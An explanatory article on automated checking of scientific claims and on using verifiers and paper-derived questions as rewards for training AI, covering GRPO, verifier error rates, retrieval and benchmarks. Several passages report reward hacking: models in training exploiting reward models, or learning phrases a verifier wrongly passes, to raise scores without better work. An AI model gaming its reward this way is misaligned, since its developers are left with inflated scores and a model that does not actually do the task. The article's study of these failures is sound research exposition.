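# Automated checking of scientific claims, and questions drawn from papers, as training signals for AI

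## Claims, evidence and rewards

Automated claim verification uses software to decide whether a statement is true. In science, the statement, or claim, usually reports a finding, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure. The software, or verifier, compares the claim with evidence, such as an abstract, a table, a dataset or the result of an experiment. Most verifiers return one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. In a related technique, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) reads a paper and writes questions whose answers a program can later check.

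Automated claim checking was first intended for fact-checkers and researchers. AI developers have since found that a program that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones can also help train a model, by providing the scores that training uses. A mistaken verdict then changes the model itself.

### Three meanings of "true"

In 2010 a research team reported in the journal *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could grow on arsenic in place of phosphorus, which biochemists consider essential to life. A verifier given that paper and the claim "this bacterium can use arsenic instead of phosphorus" should answer "supported". Yet two studies in 2012, described in Live Science's *Embattled 'arsenic life' paper retracted by journal Science 15 years after publication*, found that the microbe tolerates arsenic but cannot build itself from it. *Science* retracted the paper in July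 2025. Its authors still object to the retraction. One of them, Ariel Anbar, argues in Scientific American's *'Arsenic Life' Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* that the evidence for contamination in the original experiment was weak.

A claim can be "true" in at least three senses. It has *source support* if the cited source backs it. It has *literature support* if the published research as a whole backs it. It has *experimental confirmation* if a new, well-run experiment would find the same result. The arsenic claim has source support but, based on the evidence from 2012, lacks literature support and experimental confirmation.

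Source support takes the least work to judge because it involves only one document. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) deliberately limited the labels in SciFact, their collection of claims from biomedical papers, to this kind of judgment. Each label records how a claim relates to a single abstract. They wrote in *Fact or Fiction* that labeling a claim's overall truth would require a systematic review by a team of experts.

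Even a systematic review can be wrong about the next experiment, partly because positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. Three economists compared pooled estimates from published studies of 15 psychological phenomena with the results of replications run jointly by many laboratories, and found that the pooled effects tended to be about three times larger. The economists counted this against pooling, but *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) argues that both methods are informative. A well-known case is ego depletion, the idea that one act of self-control leaves less of it for the next. Early pooled analyses put the effect at 0.62 standard deviations, a moderate size. According to the review in *Ego Depletion in Real-Time*, later analyses that corrected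 for publication bias could not distinguish the effect from zero, and several replications failed. A verifier using all the literature published before those corrections would reasonably have labelled the effect "supported".

The gap between source support and experimental confirmation can be wide. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large replication project, repeated the tests behind 274 published positive findings, and 151 (55%) replicated. A checker that read the original papers perfectly would still have labelled all 274 findings "supported". A failed replication does not prove a claim false, but better reading would not have closed the gap. For reasons like this, Wang's OECD essay *Using machine learning to verify scientific claims* describes the task as finding evidence for and against a claim, and leaves the final ruling on its truth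 to others.

### Two lines of research

The practice of judging a claim against a text came from general fact-checking. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators turn Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims, many of them deliberately altered, and label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Annotators could use only Wikipedia, not outside knowledge. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer did not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. Wadden and colleagues applied the format to science two years later, and the COVID-19 pandemic made the work urgent by producing a rush of early and sometimes contradictory findings. The practice of drawing questions from papers began separately, with reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. Their developers needed many questions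 with checkable answers. The first came from mathematics and programming, and scientific papers looked like a further source. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), for example, drew 56,000 multiple-choice questions from articles in *Nature Communications*.

### Learning from a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers can then improve it by showing it good answers to imitate, which requires someone able to produce them, or by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the attempt was. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this stage of training, explains that this method only requires checking the policy's answer, so nobody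 has to demonstrate how to reach it.

For chatbots, the reward usually came from a second neural network that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, replaced that network with a simple checking function and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The function gave ten points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It was used on about 30,000 prompts, which consisted of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

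A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason by this method from rule-based rewards alone, with no worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's score on the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural networks for scoring because it had seen models in training exploit them, raising their scores without improving their work. This failure is known as reward hacking.

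Mathematics and programming came first because their checks already existed. A computer can compare an answer to a competition problem with the known answer, or run the tests for a coding exercise. These checks are sometimes wrong (a crude one treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers), but they take very little computing and work on thousands of attempts at once.

Most of science has no such check. Experiments are slow and expensive. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) add in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that in medicine, nobody can build a faithful simulator and learning by trial and error in the real world raises ethical problems. Liu and colleagues point out that many scientific questions, such as why the number of species in a place has declined, call for an explanation and have no single right answer. Even when a reference answer exists, a checker can miss a correct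 answer that is worded differently. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% on general science questions.

### One training step

The training method behind R1-Zero is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained another large network to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO does without it: the policy answers the same question several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage:

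advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the verifier passes two. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes the words of the two correct answers more probable and those of the other six less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Two further terms keep each update small and hold the policy near a reference copy of itself.

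In this basic form, every word of an answer receives the same advantage. Bad reasoning that ends in a lucky guess gets as much reward as a sound derivation.

| Answers passed, out of eight | Advantage of a passed answer | Advantage of a failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer, so a verifier's mistake on a difficult question can have a large effect. If the policy fails such a question eight times and the verifier mistakenly passes one of those answers, that answer receives +2.65, the largest positive value in the table.

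If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives a general formula for the chance of this, which is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ for eight answers from a policy that succeeds with probability p. The chance is about 10% at a success rate of 25% and 66% at a success rate of 5%, so about two thirds of the attempts on very hard questions waste computing. Training questions written from papers therefore need the right difficulty as well as correct answers.

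### Four jobs for a verifier

A verifier can evaluate a model, filter training data, supply the reward, or act as an arbiter whose verdict people treat as settling what is true. Two error rates describe how well it does any of these. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails. For example, a hypothetical verifier with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 20% would, on average, pass 10 of every 100 wrong outputs and fail 20 of every 100 correct ones.

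That verifier is good enough for measuring models, as long as its two error rates are the same for each model. A model that is right half the time will score 45%, and one that is right 60% of the time will score 52%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher, and anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true figures.

A verifier needs to be more accurate for filtering training data than for ranking models, because each wrong verdict can put a false answer into the data. Suppose a developer generates 100 candidate answers to hard questions, of which 10 are correct, and keeps whatever the verifier passes. It passes 8 of the correct answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. More than half of the resulting training data is false, even though the same verifier ranked two models correctly. The developer can at least inspect the data before using it, or discard doubtful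 items. Liu and colleagues, for example, had several models attempt each question and dropped the questions that most of the models marked as unanswerable.

When the verifier supplies the reward, its verdicts influence which answers it checks next. Gupta and Joshi find that purely random errors mostly slow learning down, and a reward can tolerate more of them than a filter can. But few verifiers err at random. If one tends to pass answers with a certain opening phrase, the policy will sometimes produce that phrase, receive the reward and produce it more often, until a weakness that affected one answer in a hundred affects most of them. An error rate measured before training is then out of date. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. One verifier in their survey went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model that wrote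 them grew stronger. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward may be imperfect, provided that optimising it improves the real task.

Arbiter is the hardest job for a verifier. A developer who suspects a bad reward can test the trained model on separate questions and discard the run, but an arbiter's verdict gets no such check because people act on it directly. A verifier that is accurate on average can also be unreliable when it labels a claim "supported". If one claim in ten is true, the invented verifier's "supported" is wrong 9 times in 17. An arbiter's verdict usually requires experimental confirmation as well, while source support is often enough for the other jobs. If the judged model's claims are beyond the expertise of the people who built the arbiter, they may have no independent way to measure the arbiter's error rate.

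### Why checking can be easier than answering

None of the four jobs would be feasible if checking an answer took as much ability as producing it, but checking often takes much less. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The essay also proposes a "law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Its evidence is mostly that AI has beaten the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check, so the "law" is better read as a strong regularity. Checking also isn't always easier than producing an answer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and some scientific hypotheses are far harder to check than to propose. For example, anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits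 the general population would take years.

Preparation can widen the gap between the difficulty of solving a problem and the difficulty of checking the answer. A hard competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key. Material available to the verifier but not to the policy is called privileged information, and the blog post *rethinking verifiability* counts ordinary answer keys as an example. Papers can supply richer forms of it. Goel and colleagues had a language model extract a research goal from each paper, along with a rubric listing criteria that a good plan for reaching the goal should meet. The policy received only the goal, while the grader, a language model that scored each plan, also received the rubric. The grader was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so its only advantage over the policy was the rubric.

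Even with this advantage, a grader needs judgment to decide whether a plan satisfies a criterion. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that grading is still challenging for language models, though people assume it is easier than writing. A more serious limit is that privileged information from a paper provides only source support, which doesn't establish that a claim is true. If someone had written a question from the arsenic paper in 2010, the answer key would have listed arsenic as a working substitute for phosphorus, and training would have rewarded every answer that agreed. For results that nobody has published yet, no such key exists.

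## How a claim is checked against published text

A claim in ordinary prose has no answer key to compare it with, so software that checks it against published papers has to find the evidence first. The table shows all six steps of the process for a claim about coronavirus droplets.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claim | A passage of text | "Airborne coronavirus droplets can travel six feet and stay aloft for three hours" |
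| Split it into parts | The claim | One part about the distance and one about the time |
| Retrieve papers | Each part, and a collection of papers | A short ranked list of papers |
| Pick the evidence | Each part and its papers | The sentences or passages that bear on it |
| Give a verdict | Each part and its evidence | Supported, refuted or not enough information |
| Combine the verdicts | The verdicts on all the parts | One verdict on the claim |

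Few systems carry out all six steps. Most start with a short claim that a person has already written, so they skip the first two.

### Extracting and splitting the claim

The standard form of the task comes from SciFact. It and two later works, MultiVerS and SciFact-Open, date from 2020 to 2022. Their systems are outdated, because they were neural networks trained for this one task and developers today mostly use general language models, but the papers' definitions and warnings still apply. For SciFact, Wadden and colleagues gave a system a claim and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. The system had to return the abstracts that bear on the claim, label each one as supporting or refuting it, and identify the sentences that justify the label. The 1,409 claims began as citation sentences, in which one paper describes another's findings. Claim writers, most of them life-science students, turned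 these sentences into claims without seeing the cited abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract.

Each claim had to be atomic, meaning that it states one finding about one aspect of a thing and that a single source can verify it. The droplet sentence is not atomic, because a paper might confirm the distance without mentioning the time, and then no single label would fit. Opinions are also excluded, since no abstract can confirm, for example, that governments should make people stand six feet apart.

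Automatic extraction of such claims often goes wrong. In *SciClaims*, Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025) built a pipeline that extracts claims from biomedical text, searches 4.7 million abstracts and gives verdicts. One small open language model does both the extraction and the judging. A larger model checked each extracted claim against eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was grammatical and whether the source passage supported it. With a simple prompt, 47% of the claims passed all eight. The most common fault was that a claim made no sense without its source passage. A longer prompt and a second pass that rewrote each claim raised the share to 76%.

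The verdicts on these well-formed claims were right 66% of the time, so the pipeline handled about 50% of its claims correctly from start to finish (0.76 × 0.66). The figures are rough because the judge was a language model, but errors compound this way in any pipeline.

### Finding the papers

A search can return papers that are no use, and it can miss papers that are. Precision is the share of returned items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the system returned. F1 combines them:

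F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the average of the two is 50%. For a task with several verdicts, macro-F1 averages the F1 of each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when every claim gets exactly one verdict.

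The first system for SciFact picked three abstracts for each claim by matching words. It scored an F1 of 46.5, compared with 72.7 when the researchers gave it the right abstracts. Errors in picking abstracts therefore lowered the score by more than a third.

Even so, 5,183 abstracts is a very small collection. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested five systems on 279 of the same claims, with 500,000 abstracts to search. Every system's F1 score fell by at least 15 points, and the score of the best system, MultiVerS, fell from 72.5 to 52.4.

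The systems failed in opposite ways, depending on how many irrelevant abstracts their developers had used in training. MultiVerS was trained with twenty for every relevant one. Its precision held at 74%, but its recall fell from 71% to 41%. VerT5erini, which was trained with none, kept a recall of 67%, but its precision fell from 64% to 25%. If used as a reward, MultiVerS would wrongly reject many true claims for lack of evidence, while VerT5erini would often base its verdicts on papers that prove nothing.

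True recall may be even lower. Annotators couldn't read 500,000 abstracts for each claim, so they checked only the 732 pairs of claim and abstract about which four of the systems were most confident. They found evidence in about a third. Any evidence that all four systems missed is counted as nonexistent. This method also penalises new systems, which may find correct evidence that the annotators never saw. When the researchers rescored each of the four systems as if the annotators had never seen its own suggestions, three lost about 15% of their F1.

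Checking a claim is hard partly because search engines rank papers by topic. Take the claim that COVID-19 patients often use ibuprofen for headaches. A paper reporting that ibuprofen treats headaches is on topic but doesn't help determine whether the claim is true. A paper reporting that these patients mostly take paracetamol, whatever the symptom, does help. *+VeriRel* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) gives this example and cites an earlier experiment in which adding a single on-topic but useless document to a perfect set of evidence cut fact-checking performance by 17%.

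Their remedy is a reranker, a model that reorders the first search results, trained on whether a document helps verification. A verifier takes each claim with each candidate document and outputs probabilities for the three verdicts. The document's usefulness is the probability of "supported" plus the probability of "refuted", since strong evidence in either direction helps verification. The training target is the average of this usefulness and an ordinary relevance score, except that documents known to contain evidence get a target of 1. After training, the reranker no longer needs the verifier.

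On SciFact, the new reranker raised the share of evidence abstracts ranked first from 55% to 62%. Its effect on verdicts is less certain. When MultiVerS judged the top three abstracts, its F1 rose from 65.6 to 70.0 on a reconstructed test set, but only from 72.3 to 72.5 on the official one. In the collection of 500,000 abstracts, the new reranker's top five results contained 41% of the known evidence, compared with 39% for the standard reranker, but its top three contained slightly less than the standard one's. The design also creates a risk that if the verifier confidently misreads a certain kind of abstract, the reranker will learn to retrieve more of them.

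### Picking the evidence and giving a verdict

Early systems picked the most promising sentences from an abstract and judged the claim on those alone. This can mislead when a sentence depends on its context. In one abstract, the decisive result concerned ibuprofen as a treatment for COVID-19, but only another sentence specified this. The model in *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes the claim and the whole abstract as input, predicts the verdict from all of it, and marks the sentences that support the verdict as a parallel task.

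To test whether context explained any gain, the researchers sorted 128 test cases by whether the key sentences could stand alone. On the 46 that could not, F1 was lower than on the rest, by 14% for MultiVerS and by 23% for a version that judged only extracted sentences. Over the whole of SciFact, the two versions scored 72.5 and 70.9, so the change made little difference when training data was plentiful. Given the right abstract, MultiVerS scored 81, compared with 89 for one human annotator scored against another. The researchers suggested that judging an atomic claim against a given abstract might be nearly solved with about a thousand labelled examples. The SciFact-Open results a year later do not contradict that, but they show that this step is only a small part of checking a claim.

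Whether to judge sentences singly or together is still unsettled. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared an entailment model with three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers picked five sentences for each of 2,035 claims by combining word matching with similarity of meaning. On a tuning set, this put at least one correct sentence in the top five for 94% of claims, about one percentage point more than either method alone.

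The entailment model scored each of the five sentences separately. A formula then weighted each sentence by its relevance, R, and added up the probabilities:

support = Σ R × P(follows) / [Σ R × P(follows) + Σ R × P(contradicts)]

The claim counted as supported if this number reached 0.52, and as contradicted if the matching number for contradiction did. The formula leaves out the neutral probability so that four unrelated sentences cannot outweigh one relevant one. But when nothing in the evidence bears on the claim, the formula still compares the tiny probabilities of support and contradiction that remain. One claim was judged "supported" even though 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, because the remaining 3% slightly favored support.

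The language models read all five sentences at once and did far better:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Wrongly "supported", out of 1,025 claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.32 | 447 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 179 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 35 |

This is not a fair test of entailment models in general. The researchers chose the formula and its threshold on a tuning set that had no claims labeled "not enough evidence". On the SciFact claims alone, the entailment model was about as accurate as the language models (74%, against 70 to 78%). All the "not enough evidence" claims came from one collection and all the contradicted claims from another, so a model that recognized each collection's style could have scored higher without using the evidence.

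### Opening the full text only when needed

SciFact's annotators found evidence in only 63% of the abstracts they checked. Some of the missing evidence is presumably in the body of the paper, but full texts are long and often hard to obtain. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in two stages. A language model first reads the abstract. If it answers "supported" or "contradicted", that verdict is final. If it answers "not enough information", the system looks for the full paper, splits it into chunks, picks the two closest in meaning to the claim, and passes them to a second model.

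The two stages need models that make different kinds of errors. Given only abstracts, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 34% of the unresolvable claims as supported. GPT-4, a much older model, had the most balanced errors. The researchers used GPT-5.4 for the first stage, where an overly cautious answer only means opening another paper, and GPT-4 for the second. This pairing scored a micro-F1 of 86.7 on SCitance, a test set that uses citation sentences as claims, compared with 81.3 for GPT-4 alone and 79.1 for GPT-5.4 alone.

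The system settled 61 of the 91 test claims (67%) from the abstract, 57 of them correctly. It checked the other 30 against the full text, reaching correct verdicts on 13 and wrong ones on 7. It left the remaining 10 at "not enough information", which was right for 9 of them. With so few claims, the margin of error on the overall score is about seven points either way, and the lead over GPT-4 reading only abstracts (82.2) is about four claims. The evidence that the system saves effort by not reading every full text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Settling claims from abstracts also helps because the system could obtain the full text of only 81% of the cited papers, compared with abstracts for 95%.

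The system never rechecks a claim that the first stage marks "supported", so if an abstract overstates what the paper found, the system accepts the overstatement. Like the other systems in this section, it searches only running text for evidence, so it does not cover tables and figures.

### Combining the verdicts

Splitting a claim makes each judgment easier but creates more chances for error. Suppose a true claim has five parts and the verifier correctly accepts each part 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the verifier accepts all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a strict rule that every part must pass would reject nearly one true claim in four. With ten parts, only 60% of true claims would pass, so the rule makes detailed claims more likely to be wrongly rejected. Real errors are seldom fully independent. A verifier that misreads a paper may get several parts wrong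 together, which would put the acceptance rate for true five-part claims between 77% and 95%.

An obvious fix is to let a claim through when most of its parts pass. Suppose that the verifier also wrongly accepts a false part 10% of the time, and compare a true claim with one in which a single part is false:

| Rule for accepting the claim | True claim passes | Claim with one false part passes |
|---|---|---|
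| All five parts pass | 77% | 8% |
| At least four pass | 98% | 83% |
| At least three pass | 99.9% | 99% |

Accepting claims despite one failed part recovers nearly all the true claims but also lets in most of the false ones, because a failed part looks the same whether it is false or the verifier made a mistake. Lowering the bar for each part lets in fewer false claims. If a more lenient verifier accepted 99% of true parts and 25% of false ones, the strict rule would pass 95% of true claims and 24% of those with one false part. That is still three times as many false claims as before. Only a verifier that is more accurate on each part can pass more true claims without passing more false ones. Current verifiers are also known to be weak on claims that have one false part among true ones.

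A system can show which part of a claim failed. *SciTrue* (Tan, Li and Gahegan, 2026) links each part of a claim to its own source, so that a reader can inspect and challenge the individual inferences.

Papers can also disagree. In SciFact-Open, 81 claims had evidence from at least two abstracts, and for 16 of them one abstract supported the claim and another refuted it. Often the papers addressed slightly different questions. Most of the evidence went against the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract linked drinking to a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Wadden and colleagues examined 206 pairs of claims and abstracts and found that in 44% the evidence was broader or narrower than the claim, or concerned something related to it. Because counting the abstracts for and against a claim would hide these differences, they proposed that a system should instead rewrite the claim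 to fit each abstract, for example by narrowing "teaching hospitals provide better care" to the care of gynecological cancers.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) adds a fourth verdict, "mixed evidence", for cases where a text supports one part of a claim and challenges another, or where sources conflict. Its AI agent, tested on 2,335 claims about science, climate and current affairs, recognised only 44 of the 192 mixed cases. The agent was also meant to send doubtful claims back to their author for review. It sent back 89% of the claims that needed review, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones. An author would lose some time rereading those supported claims, but in training, the same verdicts would withhold the reward from about a third of the supported claims.

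Adding a second verifier helps only if it is good at catching the first one's mistakes. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried a rule that gave a definite verdict only when the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". Every language model performed worse under this rule. For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts and overturned 133 right ones. Recall on supported claims fell from 63% to 49%, while precision stayed at 94%, so the claims that passed were no more trustworthy than before.

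### Where the false claims come from

Training a verifier requires refuted claims, but the literature contains few because citation sentences normally agree with the papers they cite. For SciFact, an expert in language technology therefore rewrote true claims to say the opposite, avoiding giveaway words such as "not".

In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) automated the writing of claims. One model turned citation sentences into short claims, which served as the supported examples. To make refuted examples, a program replaced a term in a claim with each of the twenty most closely related terms of the same type in a large medical vocabulary. A language model picked the most natural wording for each substitution, and an entailment model chose the version that most contradicted the original. In one case, a signal that "prevents"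 stimulation became one that "accelerates" it.

A verifier trained on these synthetic claims reached an F1 of 71 on SciFact, against 78 for one trained on the hand-written claims. That is a good result for very little human labour, but the labels were poor. Annotators read 100 of the automatic negations and judged only 15 to be definitely false given the original claim. Another 75 might still be true, 3 were definitely true, and 7 were too garbled to judge. Swapping one protein for another usually produces a different claim, and both claims can be true. Most of the examples labelled "refuted" should have been labelled "not enough information", and a verifier trained on them may learn to treat any changed term as a contradiction.

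The wording of a manufactured claim can also reveal its label. The usual check is to train a model on the claims alone, without evidence, and see how often it guesses the label correctly. For SciFact, such a model was right 44.5% of the time, against 75.7% for one that saw the evidence, which the dataset's creators found reassuring. But when Wright and colleagues repeated the check, a model trained on SciFact's claims alone did well above chance, while one trained on the synthetic claims stayed closer to chance. They suspected that the first model had picked up traces of the rewriting, though they noted that it might simply have known some of the facts already.

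The newer results also rely on tests whose contradicted claims were mostly written for the purpose. GPT-3.5 wrote the ones in SCitance, and all 152 in the comparison of entailment and language models are SciFact's hand-written reversals. A high score on these tests shows that a verifier can detect a reversed finding, which is easier to spot than the mistakes scientists really make. HealthVer, a collection of COVID-19 claims taken from web articles, is an exception because its refuted claims occurred naturally. MultiVerS had an F1 of 31 on HealthVer and 47 on SciFact when it was not trained on any examples from the collection being tested. HealthVer's claims are also more complex, which may explain much of the gap.

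## What claim verifiers miss

To catch the mistakes scientists actually make, a verifier may have to combine facts from different places, read a table or chart, or follow an argument through a whole paper, without flagging sound work as wrong.

### Combining facts

Suppose a trial gave a drug to 100 women with breast cancer, 60 of them finished the course, and tumors shrank in 30% of those 60. A claim that tumors shrank in 30% of the women who took the drug would have the right drug and percentage, but the result covers only the women who finished. A verifier can catch this error only by connecting the sentence with the percentage to the sentence about who finished.

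A strict verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part, so it would reject this one. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, call this rule the closed-world assumption. The verifier rejects any claim that lacks full support, even if nothing contradicts it, so "refuted" and "not enough information" become one verdict. The researchers suspected that language models often check only the most prominent part of a claim, the part that the evidence addresses most directly, which in the example is the 30%.

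Older test sets can't be used to determine whether a model follows the shortcut or the strict rule. Their makers usually wrote a false claim by changing one conspicuous detail of a true one, such as a number or the direction of a trend. The shortcut checks that detail, so it rejects the claim, as the strict rule does. Both also accept every true claim, so a model that checked only the most prominent part of each claim could get a perfect score.

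Liu and colleagues therefore built false claims whose prominent part is true. For each true claim, the language model GPT-5-mini listed five facts directly from the evidence. It added three statements that each combined at least two of the facts, and three conclusions that each combined at least two of the statements. It then made one statement or conclusion false, for instance by extending a result to a wider group, and wrote a claim to match. The five facts stayed true, so a verifier that looks up single facts finds nothing wrong. One of the researchers read all 685 claims and kept 583. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous.

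The claims concern clinical trial reports, tables and charts, with about 200 of each. The table compares two of the eight commercial models in the experiment.

| Model | Evidence | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trial reports | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tables | 75.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 2.0 |
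| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Trial reports | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Tables | 87.0% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% | 26.7 |

All eight models did worse on the new claims for all three kinds of evidence. With so few claims, none of GPT-5.4's drops would mean much alone, but 24 drops out of 24 are very unlikely to be chance. The length of the new claims does not explain the drops either, because rewriting ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style made almost no difference.

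GPT-5.4 looks far more reliable than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but much of its advantage comes from rejecting more claims overall, including 44% of the true claims about charts. Its lead is only three to four points on each kind of evidence when the score is the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of new false claims rejected.

In a test by Liu and colleagues, stricter prompts made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more claims but did not make it better at telling true claims from false ones. The five prompts ranged from an instruction to reject only what the evidence contradicts to an instruction to list every part of the claim and demand support for each. As the prompts got stricter, the model rejected more of the new false claims and also more of the true ones. On a plot of true claims accepted against false claims accepted, all five prompts fell along a single curve, and so did Claude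 Sonnet 4.5.

The models seem to have trouble combining the facts, because giving them the five relevant ones did not consistently improve their results. Adding the intermediate statements helped somewhat. Adding the conclusions brought nearly perfect results on trial reports and tables, but left little combining to do. The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on claims of this kind, using both imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It learned to reject more claims of every sort, but its reasoning did not improve. This was only one small model, but the result suggests that more training examples may not solve the problem.

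### Reading tables and figures

Many findings appear in full only in a table or figure. SciClaimEval, a competition at the evaluation campaign NTCIR-19, tested whether systems can check claims against tables and figures. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 1,633 items, which come from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Each item pairs a sentence from a paper with a table or figure, which supports the sentence in 863 cases and does not support it in 770.

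Annotators created the unsupported cases by editing the evidence and leaving the claim unchanged. They changed a number in a table, swapped two column names, flipped a graph or exchanged the labels in a legend. The same claim appears once with the original evidence and once with the altered version, so a model cannot infer the verdict from the claim's wording, as it could if annotators had rewritten the claim.

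The main score was pair accuracy, which counts a claim only if the system judges both versions correctly. A system that always answers "supported" gets about half of the single items right but none of the pairs. However, systems could exploit this design by comparing the two versions, knowing that exactly one supports the claim. The six top-ranked systems all used that knowledge.

| System | Compares the two versions | Accuracy on single items | Pair accuracy |
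|---|---|---|---|
| SciTrue | Yes | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| University of Southampton | Yes | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| TakasuLab | No | 86.5% | 73.8% |

TakasuLab had the best pair accuracy, 73.8%, of the systems that judged each item alone. This is about what we would expect from its 86.5% accuracy on single items. If its errors were independent, it would get both versions right with probability 0.865², or 75%. A system that picks the better of two versions makes only one decision per pair, so its two scores are almost the same. Southampton's system beat TakasuLab's by 12 points on pairs while judging slightly fewer single items correctly.

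Accuracy on single items is the better guide to practical use, where a verifier has one claim and one table. A second version makes the task much easier because the difference between the two shows where to look. The SciTrue team reported that, without comparing versions, Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% of pairs right on a separate development set and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.2%. By the same arithmetic, they misjudged roughly one item in seven and one in six, respectively. One of the two leading teams still reached 82.7% on that set without comparing versions, or about one error in eleven items.

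It is unclear how much of the problem comes from reading images. Systems that received the tables as structured text did no better than those that received pictures, though few teams tried this and most had tuned their systems for images. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that two older open models caught fewer of 145 errors in manuscripts when given the figures than when given the text alone. Neither model caught any of the errors that reversed a trend.

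Ho and colleagues say that people can spot most of the mismatches in SciClaimEval fairly easily, and they don't know how common such mismatches are in real papers. Scores may be lower on evidence that takes expertise to read, such as medical scans or crystal structures.

### Following a whole paper

In all these tests, the verifier is given the claim to check. A verifier that reviews a whole paper also has to find the errors. Its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags. A verifier with a recall of 55% misses the other 45%, which is its false acceptance rate for individual errors.

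*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 32 had led to a retraction. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Over four attempts, it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

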